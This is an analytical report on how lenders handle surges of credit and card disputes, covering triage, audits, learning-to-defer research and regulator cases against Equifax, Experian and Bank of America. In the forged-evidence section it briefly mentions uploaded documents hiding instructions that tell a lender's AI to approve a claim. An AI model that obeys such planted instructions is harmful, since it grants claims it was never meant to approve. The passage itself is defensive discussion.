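The order required Goldman to pay at least $19.8 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, and Apple paid a $25 million penalty. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. The CFPB terminated Apple's order in September 2025.

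### Deciding which cases come first

Reviewing the cases with the nearest deadlines first works well in a short surge. A lender that handles both credit-report and card disputes can review the credit-report disputes first, because card disputes usually allow more time. In a long surge, though, the card disputes eventually come due too. Reviewers then open every case just before its deadline, too late to ask the consumer for a missing document.

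The lender could instead start with the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. At 625 arrivals a day, staff would review the 510 most serious and leave 115 unreviewed, so the lender would still have to decide what happens to those. Harm is also hard to judge from the file. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran, told ProPublica that the bureaus had wrongly deleted ten years of mortgage history and that he could not refinance his home. His case involved no disputed charge, so a ranking by dollar amount would have put it last.

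Asking consumers at intake whether they have a loan or rental application pending would help identify cases where delay could do the most harm. But developers of dispute-writing software would soon set it to answer yes every time, so the lender might have to ask for a copy of the application. A workable compromise is to rank cases by harm and move any case to the front once it is within five working days of its deadline.

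The lender also needs to measure its backlog early. The CFPB now counts a complaint as backlog only after it has waited more than 30 calendar days. Because the agency forwards most complaints the same day, this definition separates neglected cases from routine work. A lender with a 30-day deadline that used the same definition would count only cases that were already late.

### Reserve staff and fewer arrivals

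Reserve reviewers help most if the lender calls on them before the backlog is large. In the example, the backlog reaches 2,550 cases after about 22 working days, and a new case then waits five working days. If the lender adds eight trained reviewers then, the team can clear 750 cases a day and catch up in about 20 working days. If it waits until day 93, catching up with the same eight reviewers takes 86 working days. Adding only the four reviewers that the higher volume requires would stop the backlog from growing, but the team would clear just five more cases a day than arrive, too few to eliminate either backlog within a year.

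Reserve reviewers need regular practice on disputes, because untrained staff work more slowly and may make more mistakes. They could come from the lender's fraud or customer service teams, but those teams may be busiest when disputes rise. As complaints to the CFPB rose, the agency instead proposed cutting its consumer response team by 40 percent from its size at the beginning of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

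Some consumer questions can be resolved without a dispute. Kumar and Mathur describe a TransUnion chatbot that identifies what a consumer wants, retrieves relevant passages from a knowledge base and uses a language model to write an answer. A consumer who doesn't recognize a lender's legal name might only need an explanation, and one with a real dispute can still file it. Kumar and Mathur forecast that the chatbot will reduce volume by about 15 percent.

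Even if the forecast is right, a 15 percent reduction would only bring the example lender's disputes down from 625 to 531 a day, still 21 more than the staff can clear. The chatbot would also remove the easiest cases. If the 94 it resolved would have taken reviewers only three minutes each, the staff would save less than five hours a day, but they are 23 hours short. The lender would also have to check that consumers who leave the chat got an answer rather than gave up. Letting consumers file a dispute at any point would avoid repeating Apple's mistake with the second form.

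Making complaints harder to file also reduces volume. According to American Banker, the CFPB has adopted two-factor authentication, identity and address checks, and a requirement that consumers use the standard dispute process before they complain. This last change sends work back to the bureaus and lenders. An expert told National Mortgage News that limiting the number of complaints from one internet address would also keep out people who file from libraries, housing shelters and legal aid offices. A lender could also take some categories of dispute out of the review queue by letting AI decide them alone.

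### What happens when time runs out

A lender needs to decide in advance what happens to a dispute that no one has reviewed by the deadline. The law already requires unverified credit-report entries to be deleted or modified. The CFPB's order against Goldman set a similar default for card disputes. If the bank fails to acknowledge a billing error notice on time, it must credit the full disputed amount or otherwise ensure that the consumer does not have to pay.

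Deciding expired disputes in the consumer's favor gives the lender a reason to hire more reviewers. If the lender in the example let 115 card disputes a day expire and credited each one with $197, the average for a successful dispute, it would pay out about $22,700 a day. Even if it owed two-thirds of that money anyway, the remaining $7,600 a day would far exceed the pay of four more reviewers, though chargebacks might recover some of the money. If the lender could reject unreviewed disputes instead, it would save money by falling behind, but Regulation Z does not allow this for billing errors.

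If disputes that staff can't review in time are decided in the consumer's favor, credit repair firms could win invalid claims by overwhelming the reviewers. American Banker reports that the CFPB has accused such firms of clogging the system with masses of AI-generated disputes so that lenders and bureaus delete legitimate debts. This risk is a strong argument for keeping reserve staff, but a weak one for rejecting unread disputes, since the mass filings also delay honest consumers.

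If no one has reviewed a small card claim by the deadline, the AI's proposal to accept it can take effect. A proposal to reject one goes to a reserve reviewer several days before the deadline, and if that reviewer cannot reach it either, the lender credits the consumer. This is safer than letting every proposal take effect at the deadline, which would be simpler but would remove human review from the cases that the lender had meant a person to decide.

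Lenders need their own rule for handling challenges to credit decisions, because a refusal stands if nobody reviews the applicant's request. A lender could set a deadline and send any request still unreviewed by then to a senior underwriter, instead of approving the loan by default.

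## AI decides alone in pre-approved categories

Under bounded autonomy, AI settles disputes on its own in pre-approved categories. This shortens the review queue, but if a category is poorly defined, the AI will repeat a mistake until someone notices. Studies of how to divide cases between people and AI have used fraud alerts, exam questions and images, mostly with simulated reviewers. None has used live credit disputes. The lender calculations in this section use invented numbers, and the examples of gaming and forgery are hypothetical.

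### How a lender draws a category

When choosing which disputes the AI can decide alone, the lender starts with the type of dispute, which determines what evidence can settle it. The lender's own records show whether a merchant charged a card twice, but a claim that a sofa never arrived depends on the merchant's delivery records, which are harder to check.

An amount limit caps the loss from a single mistake on a card dispute. It works less well for disputes over credit reports, because a false record of a missed $30 payment could make a mortgage more expensive.

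Payments companies recommend such limits only in general terms. In PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* (2026), Ben Griefer, president of Maverick Payments, writes that AI agents may compile the evidence for a chargeback but that a person should approve the final ruling if the value is high. In *How AI Can Make Fraud & Dispute Resolution Faster, More Transparent*, Chmielewski, a co-founder of Quavo, which sells dispute software, suggests automating "straightforward claims". Neither gives an amount or names a lender that has published its limits.

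The definition of each category should also list the evidence AI needs to decide a case. If any of that evidence is missing, AI should ask for it or pass the case to a person.

The lender then chooses which outcomes AI can reach. If AI is allowed to accept claims but not reject them, it cannot cause a false rejection by itself. This also fits Regulation Z, which requires an investigation only before a rejection. However, it may lead to more false acceptances.

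Some disputes should go to a person regardless of the amount. A consumer who reports identity theft may need a new card and a check of her other accounts as well as a refund. A consumer who mentions a recent death in the family, or a partner who controls her money, may need help that AI would miss if it considered only the charge.

Finally, the lender can require a minimum level of confidence, which is the AI's own estimate of how likely it is to be right.

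### A sample rule and three cases

A rule for duplicate charges might let AI credit one of the two charges without review if:

1. the consumer says that a merchant charged her twice for one purchase;
2. the lender's records show two completed charges from that merchant for the same amount, no more than a minute apart, and no refund;
3. the amount is under $50;
4. nothing in her message or account suggests identity theft or vulnerability;
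5. she has had fewer than three automatic credits in the past 12 months; and
6. the AI's confidence in its classification is above a threshold that the lender has tested.

AI sends every other case to a person and may not reject any claim.

Suppose a café charges a consumer $18 twice within 20 seconds, and she asks for a refund of one charge. Her claim meets all six conditions, so AI credits the $18 and tells her.

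Another consumer makes the same complaint, but her two $18 charges are four hours apart. She may have bought lunch twice, or the café may have submitted the first charge again. Her claim fails condition 2 and goes to an employee, who can ask the café for receipts.

A consumer with two $18 charges 20 seconds apart writes that she has never been to the café and can't find her card. Her claim fails conditions 1 and 4 and goes to the fraud team. An AI system that looked only at the charges would have credited one of them but still harmed her, because it would have left the other on her bill and left a thief with a working card.

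The rule will still lead to some mistakes. If a consumer buys two identical sandwiches in separate transactions and later claims one was a duplicate, the AI will refund her and the café may lose the sale. The lender needs an audit to find out how common such mistakes are.

### Coverage and error

Raising the confidence threshold reduces the number of wrong decisions by AI but also lowers coverage, the share of disputes that AI decides without a person. The table groups 10,000 disputes by the AI's confidence. As in the earlier example, the AI is wrong in 400 of them.

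| AI's confidence | Disputes | Wrong proposals | Error rate in this band | Coverage if AI decides this band and all higher ones | Error rate among AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 95–99% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 70% | 0.9% |
| 90–95% | 1,500 | 90 | 6% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Under 90% | 1,500 | 250 | 17% | 100% | 4.0% |

If the lender lowers its threshold from 95 to 90 percent, coverage rises to 85 percent and the error rate among the AI's decisions is still only 1.8 percent. But the AI is wrong in 6 percent of the newly added disputes. The overall error rate stays low because easier cases outnumber these disputes.

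The earlier error formula helps to find a sensible threshold for letting AI decide alone. Reviewers who correct half of the AI's mistakes and wrongly change 1 percent of its correct proposals reduce errors only where the AI is wrong more than about 2 percent of the time. In the top band, 95 percent and above, they would increase wrong outcomes from 20 to about 60, but in the 90–95 percent band they would reduce them from 90 to about 59. If AI decides alone in the top band and these reviewers check the rest, about 257 outcomes are wrong, compared with 296 if they check everything.

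This comparison assumes that reviewers are equally good in every band. Cases that are hard for AI may also be hard for people. On the other hand, 11 percent of the proposals in the smaller queue are wrong, instead of 4 percent, and people tend to notice mistakes more often when they are more common.

### Why stated confidence needs testing

The AI in the table is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 90 to 95 percent confident, it is right 94 percent of the time. A language model may not be well calibrated. When asked how sure it is, it generates a number the same way it generates any other text, and answers it marks "95 percent" are not guaranteed to be right 95 percent of the time.

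Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, generated 20 answers to each question with two small language models. On school mathematics problems, the smaller model's rate of agreement was close to its accuracy. On medical exam questions, agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79 percent of the time and the other 68 percent.

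Larger models may do better, and agreement is a different measure from stated confidence. But because the results differed between the two subjects, a score that works for one type of dispute may not work for another. An AI system that misreads a date on a bank statement may also misread it the same way 20 times, so its answers can agree and still be wrong.

To test whether the AI's stated confidence is accurate, a lender can have experienced staff decide a sample of disputes, group the AI's answers by confidence, and count how many were right in each group. The lender should base the threshold on these measured error rates, not on the AI's stated confidence. If answers given with 99 percent confidence are right 94 percent of the time, the lender should treat them as 94 percent likely to be right.

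When AI decides alone, the lender also loses information needed to correct it. Saketos and colleagues note that a system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the case to an expert. If it overestimates its accuracy at one level of confidence, it stops sending those cases and gets no expert answers that could correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until it has collected enough expert answers. In their tests on medical questions, a version that treated the confidence score as its actual accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version. A lender can limit the problem by continuing to send a random share of the AI's cases to human reviewers.

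Their model also includes a queue for expert review, and the best policy sends experts fewer cases as the queue grows. In their main experiment, a wrong answer costs four times as much as an expert's review, before any cost of waiting. At these costs, the best policy never consults an expert about an answer with more than about a 69 percent chance of being right, even when the queue is empty. This approach may be reasonable for some services, but a lender that adopted it would accept less certain AI decisions on busy days. Such a lender should at least set a minimum confidence that applies however long the queue is.

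### What an audit can show

Before approving a category, the lender can have AI propose outcomes without carrying them out. Experienced staff then use the original documents to decide a random sample of the same disputes, without seeing the AI's answers.

Suppose they check 299 disputes and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%

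and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The lender can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. With only 298 disputes, the chance would be just over 5 percent. For any sample of n disputes without an error, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n.

A sample with some errors can also support approval. If staff find three errors in 1,000 disputes, the observed error rate is 0.3 percent. If the true rate were 0.77 percent, the sample would contain three or fewer errors only about 5 percent of the time, so the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.8 percent.

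The smaller audit often fails good systems. An AI that is wrong in 0.3 percent of disputes has a 59 percent chance of making at least one error in 299, which is enough to fail. In an audit of 1,000 disputes, the lender can allow up to four errors and still conclude that the error rate is below 1 percent. The same AI would pass that audit about 82 percent of the time.

These figures depend on how the lender chooses the sample. The lender has to draw it at random from all the disputes the AI would put in the category, including those that do not belong there. If staff first remove the misclassified cases, the audit will miss one of the most serious kinds of error.

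The audit also depends on the auditors catching the AI's mistakes. If they miss a quarter of them, finding no errors in a sample of 299 cases shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.3 percent, not 1 percent. To catch more mistakes, two people could decide each case separately and discuss any disagreement, at roughly twice the cost.

The lender must fix the sample size and the pass mark in advance. If it keeps drawing samples until one has no errors, the 95 percent confidence level no longer applies. Testing many categories creates a similar problem. If a lender audits ten categories that each have an error rate of 1 percent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass with no errors in a sample of 299.

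An overall limit on the error rate also may not hold for a small group within the category. If AI proposed rejecting only 30 of the 299 disputes, an audit that finds no errors shows only that its error rate for proposed rejections is below 9.5 percent. A lender that wants AI to reject claims needs to audit a separate sample of rejections.

An audit's results apply only to the system and the kinds of dispute that the lender tested. A new model, new instructions or a new group of merchants may require another audit. The lender also has to decide what error rate is acceptable, as well as check whether the AI meets it. Even a 1 percent error rate means 1,000 wrong outcomes in 100,000 disputes.

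### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends disputes to people when the AI's confidence is low, even if the people reviewing them would do worse. In learning to defer, a model also estimates how likely each person is to be right, then uses that estimate to choose who should take the case.

Much of the earlier work closest to credit disputes concerns fraud. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for teams that review suspicious bank account applications. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent, and another uses past decisions to estimate whether each analyst would judge it correctly. The system then assigns each case in a batch to the AI or an analyst, taking into account the cost of each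 kind of mistake and each analyst's workload limit.

The system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4 percent. In one of the six combinations of costs and alert rates tested, it did no better than assigning cases at random. The nine analysts were synthetic, meaning a formula generated their decisions. Researchers often use synthetic analysts because few datasets record many people's decisions. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset of fraud alerts, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts.

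Workload limits can change who should take a case. Suppose a reviewer is right about 90 percent of identity theft claims and 98 percent of duplicate charges, while AI is right about 70 and 97 percent. The reviewer is better at both, but if she has time for only one case, she should take the identity theft claim, where she adds 20 percentage points instead of one. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that the best policy in effect subtracts a penalty for the time of each person or AI system from their expected accuracy. If the penalty is 5 points for the reviewer and zero for the AI, she scores 85 against the AI's 70 on identity theft and takes that claim, but she scores 93 against 97 on the duplicate charge, which goes to the AI.

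The method learns these accuracies as cases arrive, and it outperformed random assignment on tabular, text and image data. It assumes that the correct answer becomes available immediately, but in credit disputes the answer may never become available.

Other recent work accounts for changes in reviewers over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests reviewers whose availability and accuracy drift, in some cases from perfect accuracy to guessing. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model people who improve briefly as they warm up and then become less accurate as they handle more cases. Their system sets a maximum and a minimum share of cases for people, and it beat the other methods at every level of coverage they tested.

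That experiment used real images but simulated the fatigue. If real reviewers do not tire in this way, the system may give difficult cases to AI for no good reason. Andersson and colleagues' study of Swedish nurses, which found no evidence of decision fatigue, suggests that lenders should measure the effect in their own staff before they use it to assign cases.

Alves and colleagues warn that learning to defer may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, who then looks worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases for a fair comparison. They also warn against training AI only for the cases it is likely to keep, because it would then do badly on the others if reviewers were absent and it had to decide them.

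For most lenders, the safest way to use this method is to let fixed rules determine which disputes AI may settle alone, then use the method to choose among reviewers for the rest. A manager can read and approve the rule about duplicate charges, but would find it much harder to approve a model that changes which disputes go to humans as it learns.

### Misclassification and a changing caseload

An error at intake can put a dispute under the wrong rule. Suppose AI places 2,000 disputes a month in the duplicate-charge category and 10 of them are really identity theft claims. A random audit of 299 would miss all 10 about one time in five. Even if auditors checked all 2,000, these mistakes alone would produce an error rate of 0.5 percent, which is within a 1 percent limit.

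The lender should therefore test the classifier separately on past identity theft claims and count how many it would send to an automatic category. The lender can also have the AI show the consumer its interpretation of her claim and let her correct it before the dispute closes.

The error rate in a category can also rise without any change to the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.3 percent of ordinary duplicate charges but in 5 percent of those for event tickets, because people often buy two tickets at the same price. If tickets make up 10 percent of the category, the overall error rate is about 0.8 percent. If they grow to 40 percent during the concert season, it rises to about 2.2 percent.

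*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organizations monitor and control AI in use. It explains that accuracy can fall as incoming data change, even while the system appears to run normally. Software can watch for such changes, but the review found that few studies had tested these controls in realistic working conditions. A simple control for disputes is to track the mix of merchants, amounts and claim types, and to send any unfamiliar or fast-growing group of disputes to human reviewers until the lender has audited it.

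### Gradual widening

Lenders have strong commercial reasons to widen a category in which the AI seems to work well. Chmielewski advises them to start small and "scale up as you see results". He claims automation can cut the staff needed for 100,000 disputes a year from ten to three. These figures come from a vendor, and staff savings are not evidence that the AI decides correctly.

Each extension can look safe when the lender measures the error rate across the whole category. Suppose AI decides 10,000 disputes over duplicate charges under $50 and gets 30 wrong. The lender raises the limit to $100, which adds 500 disputes, and the AI gets 20 of those wrong. The category's error rate rises only from 0.3 to about 0.5 percent, but the AI gets 4 percent of the new disputes wrong.

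The lender can prevent this by requiring a separate audit of the disputes that each extension would add. Approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that someone has to justify the current limits again. The person who renews it should not have a target for reducing staff costs.

### Claimants who learn the limit

People may work out that a lender refunds claims under $50 without review, and some will make false claims for $49. The sample rule gives some protection because the lender's own records must show two charges. A rule that relied only on the consumer's statement would be much easier to exploit.

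Random checks make repeated abuse riskier. If staff review 10 percent of the claims that qualify for an automatic refund, someone who makes ten false claims has about a 35 percent chance of avoiding review on all ten. A cap on automatic credits limits the loss further. Under the sample rule, a consumer can receive at most three in a year, worth less than $150. A person should review any further claims instead of the system automatically rejecting them, since a consumer can have several legitimate disputes with merchants in a year.

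The lender can also look for an unusual number of claims just below the limit. If it receives 400 claims between $45 and $50 but only 100 between $50 and $55, it has reason to investigate, but it should not presume that any one of the 400 is false.

Keeping the exact limit secret may slow this kind of abuse, but people can find the limit by trying different amounts. Secrecy also prevents honest consumers and outside researchers from judging whether the arrangement is fair. Publishing the general categories while varying the random checks seems a reasonable compromise.

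### Forged evidence

Generative AI can produce a convincing cancellation email or delivery notice in seconds. An uploaded document may also contain hidden instructions for the lender's AI to approve the claim. A complete set of documents is therefore a weak condition for an automatic decision, because a forger can supply all of them.

The strongest control is to rely on evidence the lender obtains itself, such as its own transaction records or a delivery company's tracking data. Where only the consumer can supply the evidence, the lender could allow automatic refunds for very small amounts and send the rest to staff. The same caution applies to merchants' evidence, since a merchant can forge proof of delivery.

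Software that detects forgeries can help staff decide where to look, but it should not reject claims. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are forged, and the software detects 90 of them but also flags 2 percent of the genuine ones. It will flag 198 genuine documents, so more than two-thirds of the flagged documents will be genuine.

### When to suspend a category

The lender needs rules that stop the AI even before anyone understands what has gone wrong, because some problems will develop too quickly to diagnose first. A daily cap on the number and total value of automatic refunds limits the damage from a sudden attack or software fault. If the AI normally grants 40 refunds a day in a category, the lender might let it grant up to 100 and send any further disputes that day to staff.

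Random checks can also trigger a suspension. Suppose staff recheck 100 of the AI's decisions each week, and software suspends the category if they find two or more errors. If the true error rate is 0.3 percent, the rule will suspend the category by chance about once every 27 weeks. If the rate jumps to 5 percent, the rule has a 96 percent chance of stopping the AI in the first week. If the rate rises only to 2 percent, the chance is about 60 percent each week.

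The lender should also suspend automatic decisions when it changes the model or its instructions, until the new version passes an audit. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that automatically block an update from reaching users if it fails a required test.

A suspension sends the category's disputes back to the review queue. In the earlier example of 625 disputes a day, the 17 reviewers can keep up if AI settles 125 of them, but during a suspension the backlog grows by 115 a day. Without reserve staff, managers may be tempted to restart the AI before anyone has found the cause, so someone who is not responsible for the backlog should decide when to restart it.

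## Outcomes with no human decision

A dispute can close without a person deciding whether the consumer is right. Software may apply a fixed rule, accept another company's answer, match the purchase to earlier ones, or read the evidence and choose an outcome. Unlike bounded autonomy, this arrangement also closes hard cases automatically. Most of the evidence comes from US regulators' cases against two credit bureaus and a bank's prepaid card program. These cases concern fixed rules more than modern AI. The calculations use invented numbers.

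### How one fault repeats

Suppose a bank statement gives March 4 as "04/03" and the lender's AI reads it as April 3. A consumer who paid on time appears to have paid a month late, and the AI rejects her dispute. It will make the same mistake with that bank's other customers, and if she sends the statement again, she will probably get the same answer. An employee could misread the date too, but the next employee might read it correctly.

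If each of 10,000 disputes has an independent 4 percent chance of a wrong outcome, the lender can expect about 400 errors, with a 95 percent chance that the number falls between about 360 and 440. If instead a software update has a 4 percent chance of containing a fault that makes every outcome wrong, the expected number is still 400, but the lender will have either no errors or 10,000. Extra staff to answer complaints might be enough to handle about 400 errors but would be useless against 10,000.

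Human reviewers can also repeat a mistake. Chrysler Financial had trained the employee who handled Gary Sullivan's dispute not to read the account notes, so a colleague with the same training would have missed the same evidence. But an employee who reviews many disputes may notice that customers of one bank keep complaining about dates, and ask why. When software closes every dispute, nobody sees the pattern unless the lender assigns someone to look for it.

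Repeated errors are easier to trace than scattered human mistakes, which share no common feature to search for. Once someone finds the fault, the lender can search its logs for every dispute with the same date format and correct them all.

### Equifax

The CFPB's January 2025 order describes how Equifax, a credit bureau, closed disputes with little human judgment. The agency found that the failures went back to at least October 2017 and harmed millions of consumers. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

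Equifax first lost information about disputes at intake. Consumers who used the website had to choose from a menu of descriptions that covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal dispute codes. For disputes by phone or mail, the company's procedures steered agents toward a few generic codes. Each dispute then typically took one of three paths.

| Path | What Equifax sent out | What settled the dispute |
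|---|---|---|
| Furnisher (most disputes about accounts and debts) | One or two numeric codes, sometimes a short description, and the consumer's documents | The furnisher's two-digit reply code |
| Public records vendor (bankruptcies) | An automated request without the consumer's documents | The vendor's reply |
| Internal (a limited number) | Nothing | Equifax's own rules, including which documents it accepted as proof |

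When a dispute went to the furnisher, Equifax's software carried out the instruction in the furnisher's two-digit reply code. The CFPB called the process "almost entirely automated". Suppose a consumer attached a letter from her lender confirming that she had paid a debt, but the lender replied with the code for "accurate". Equifax would keep the debt on her report without comparing the reply with the letter. If the lender's reply was also automated, no one at either company would have considered her evidence.

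Equifax had automated rules to deal with illogical replies, but the rules missed some. It also had no process for considering whether a particular furnisher was often wrong. A fault in one lender's records could therefore pass into thousands of credit reports, and each dispute would look like an isolated case.

For bankruptcy disputes, Equifax relied on its vendor's automated search of public records. It did not meaningfully audit the results, and its policies did not tell agents to check PACER, the federal courts' inexpensive online record system, even when a consumer's documents contradicted the search results. As a result, Equifax wrongly deleted some bankruptcies and wrongly kept others.

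A consumer with good evidence could lose a dispute because of Equifax's rules on proof. A document generally had to show her name, address and full account number, and depending on the source it might also need the furnisher's letterhead. A genuine statement that showed only part of the account number would fail. Equifax did not publish these criteria or tell consumers why a document had failed, so they could not know what to send instead. Its agents also never reviewed most of the documents consumers submitted online, which violated company policy. Between 2017 and 2019 these unread documents included police reports about identity theft.

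If a consumer disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, Equifax presumed that further disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no adequate way to check whether a failed first investigation had led the consumer to dispute the item again. The policy treated repeated disputes as a reason to stop investigating, although they are one of the best signs of a recurring fault.

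Automation also spread mistakes in replies to consumers. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 consumers that it was still investigating when it had already finished. In 2020, the company found that letters to about 50,000 people had misstated how their bankruptcy cases ended.

Many of the furnishers' unreviewed replies were presumably correct, but Equifax had no reliable way to find the ones that weren't.

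The order included a $15 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. It also covered a fault outside dispute handling, in which Equifax put test code on a live scoring server and sold inaccurate credit scores. Koo (2026) reports in *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* that the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over a coding error that gave lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022.

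### The case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian, another of the three largest bureaus, ten days before it issued the Equifax order. Experian denies wrongdoing. The allegations below come from the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), filed in June. A second amended complaint replaced it in August and kept the central claim that Experian relied excessively on furnishers.

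Experian typically processes more than a million disputes a month and, according to the CFPB, regularly accepted replies from furnishers that could not be true. Some listed an overdue balance larger than the total balance. Others showed a borrower first falling behind on a loan a month after paying it off. The agency alleges that Experian sometimes changed such replies under preset rules until they looked consistent, without asking the furnisher which figure was right. If that is true, the software removed the contradiction that would have let a later reader notice a mistake.

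The website's menu also made some disputes hard to express. A consumer who had settled a debt for less than the full amount had to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then sent the furnisher a general code about the account's status, although its agents used a specific code for settlements when consumers phoned or wrote.

Experian allegedly failed to forward more than 2 million disputes to furnishers on time between January 2018 and October 2021. It also allegedly deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts between February 2019 and February 2020 instead of investigating them within 30 days, then processed the disputes late and restored some of the deleted information. Consumers who checked their reports after the deletion but before the restoration would have thought they had won their disputes.

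A smaller failure occurred despite human review. In 2020, furnishers tried to remove people wrongly listed as joint users of an account, and Experian's software rejected some of these corrections. Experian's agents then reviewed the disputes manually but did not remove the joint users either. More than 1,700 files stayed wrong, according to the complaint. Human review after a software failure helps only if the reviewer understands the fault and can correct the record.

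Experian (2025) called the lawsuit "completely without merit" and contrary to longstanding regulatory and judicial precedent. It told Fortune that it takes great steps to investigate every dispute thoroughly.

The CFPB kept this case when its priorities changed, though it dropped six other credit-reporting cases, according to Goodwin. The court dismissed earlier versions of the complaint in whole or in part because of time limits, but in October 2025 it refused to dismiss the current version. In January 2026 it struck Experian's defense based on the CFPB's delay in suing but allowed four others that the agency had challenged, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). The two sides are still exchanging evidence, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

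### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America's failure began when it received more claims than it could handle. The bank issued prepaid debit cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states, and the pandemic brought a surge in claims of unauthorized transactions. Regulation E, a different federal rule from the one for credit cards, governed these disputes, but the bank had a similar duty to investigate.

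Until late September 2020, the bank's investigation of a claim could include comparing the transaction with the cardholder's habits, checking footage from a cash machine, and contacting her for more information. The bank then introduced an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and, in most cases, froze the account. A cardholder whose account was frozen lost access to her remaining benefits as well as the disputed money.

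The CFPB found in its July 2022 order that the bank relied solely on the filter to reject claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. Tens of thousands of those rejections in California alone were wrong. Some people went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

The bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable." But according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, criminals had indeed claimed benefits and then filed false error claims to get more money. Investigating every claim slowly would have left honest cardholders waiting, but the bank could have used the filter to choose which claims to investigate first.

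The bank also ran the filter on old cases and reversed permanent credits that more than 11,000 Californians had already received after the earlier type of investigation. Rerunning past cases through software can quickly introduce errors into thousands of decisions, as well as correct them.

The bank paid $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency without admitting or denying the findings, according to JD Supra. The CFPB's order also required the bank to compensate the cardholders it had wrongly denied.

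### When matching data settles a fraud claim

Card networks have their own rules for deciding some disputes automatically. Since April 2023, merchants have been able to use Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 when a cardholder says that an online or other remote purchase was fraudulent. Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023) sets out the test. The merchant must generally produce two earlier purchases that:

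- are between 120 and 365 days old;
- have no fraud report or fraud dispute against them; and
- share at least two of four details with the disputed purchase: the customer's user ID, shipping address, internet address and device. One of the two must be the internet address or the device.

Suppose a consumer disputes a $90 order from a shoe shop. The shop finds orders from six and eight months ago that came from the same phone and went to the same address. If the shop supplies this data before the lender files the dispute, Visa blocks the filing and the lender bears the loss instead of the shop, according to *Compelling Evidence 3.0 (CE3.0) in the Pre-dispute and Pre-arbitration Environments* by Verifi, Visa's dispute-prevention business.

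If the lender has already filed the dispute, the merchant's bank gets one attempt to submit the data. Visa's software validates the data and sends it to the lender, which has 30 days to respond. The lender can decline and go to arbitration if it has evidence against the match, so a person may still decide the outcome in this case.

A match is good evidence that the cardholder, or someone close to her, made the purchase. But a teenager who orders shoes on his mother's phone would produce the same match. So would a thief who had made two small purchases five months earlier, if the cardholder never noticed them and so never reported them. The software would then treat the thief's earlier purchases as proof that the new one was genuine.

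The rule determines only whether the merchant or the lender bears the loss, and does not settle the consumer's separate claim under Regulation Z. A lender that has just lost the chargeback may mistakenly treat the match as settling her claim too. It should first ask her about the two earlier purchases, because her answers might reveal either the teenager or the thief.

In *Fraudster or not?*, payments consultant Mekkaoui describes a wider shift in fraud disputes from human judgment to data matching, and names Mastercard's First-Party Trust as an equivalent program. Her article gives her view of the industry rather than measured results. She expects data matching to favor large platforms that collect a lot of data over small merchants that don't. She also expects problems when consumers let AI agents shop for them. Data matching may link the agent to the consumer, but the lender would also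 have to find out whether the consumer had authorized the agent to make that purchase.

### What an AI agent has to get right

Unlike the rule-based systems above, an AI agent could read a letter and decide what it meant. To close a card dispute alone, it would have to identify the right charge, classify the claim, collect the evidence, decide, post any credit and notify the consumer. If each step succeeded 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the agent would get all six right in only about 89 percent of disputes.

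An average success rate also does not show whether failures are scattered or repeated. Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of test disputes, and the lender runs every dispute four times. The first agent has a 10 percent chance of failing on any attempt, so it will succeed all four times in about 66 percent of disputes. The second always completes the same 90 percent of disputes and always fails the rest, so it will succeed all four times in 90 percent. The second agent looks more reliable by this measure, but a consumer whose dispute is among the other 10 percent can never get the right answer by trying again.

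By running each test dispute several times, a lender can learn whether errors occur at random or are concentrated in a particular kind of case. The test also needs to check whether the dispute was decided correctly. An agent might follow every instruction, post the correct code and send a polite letter while applying a policy that rejects valid claims. A benchmark that compares the agent's actions with that policy would count this as success.

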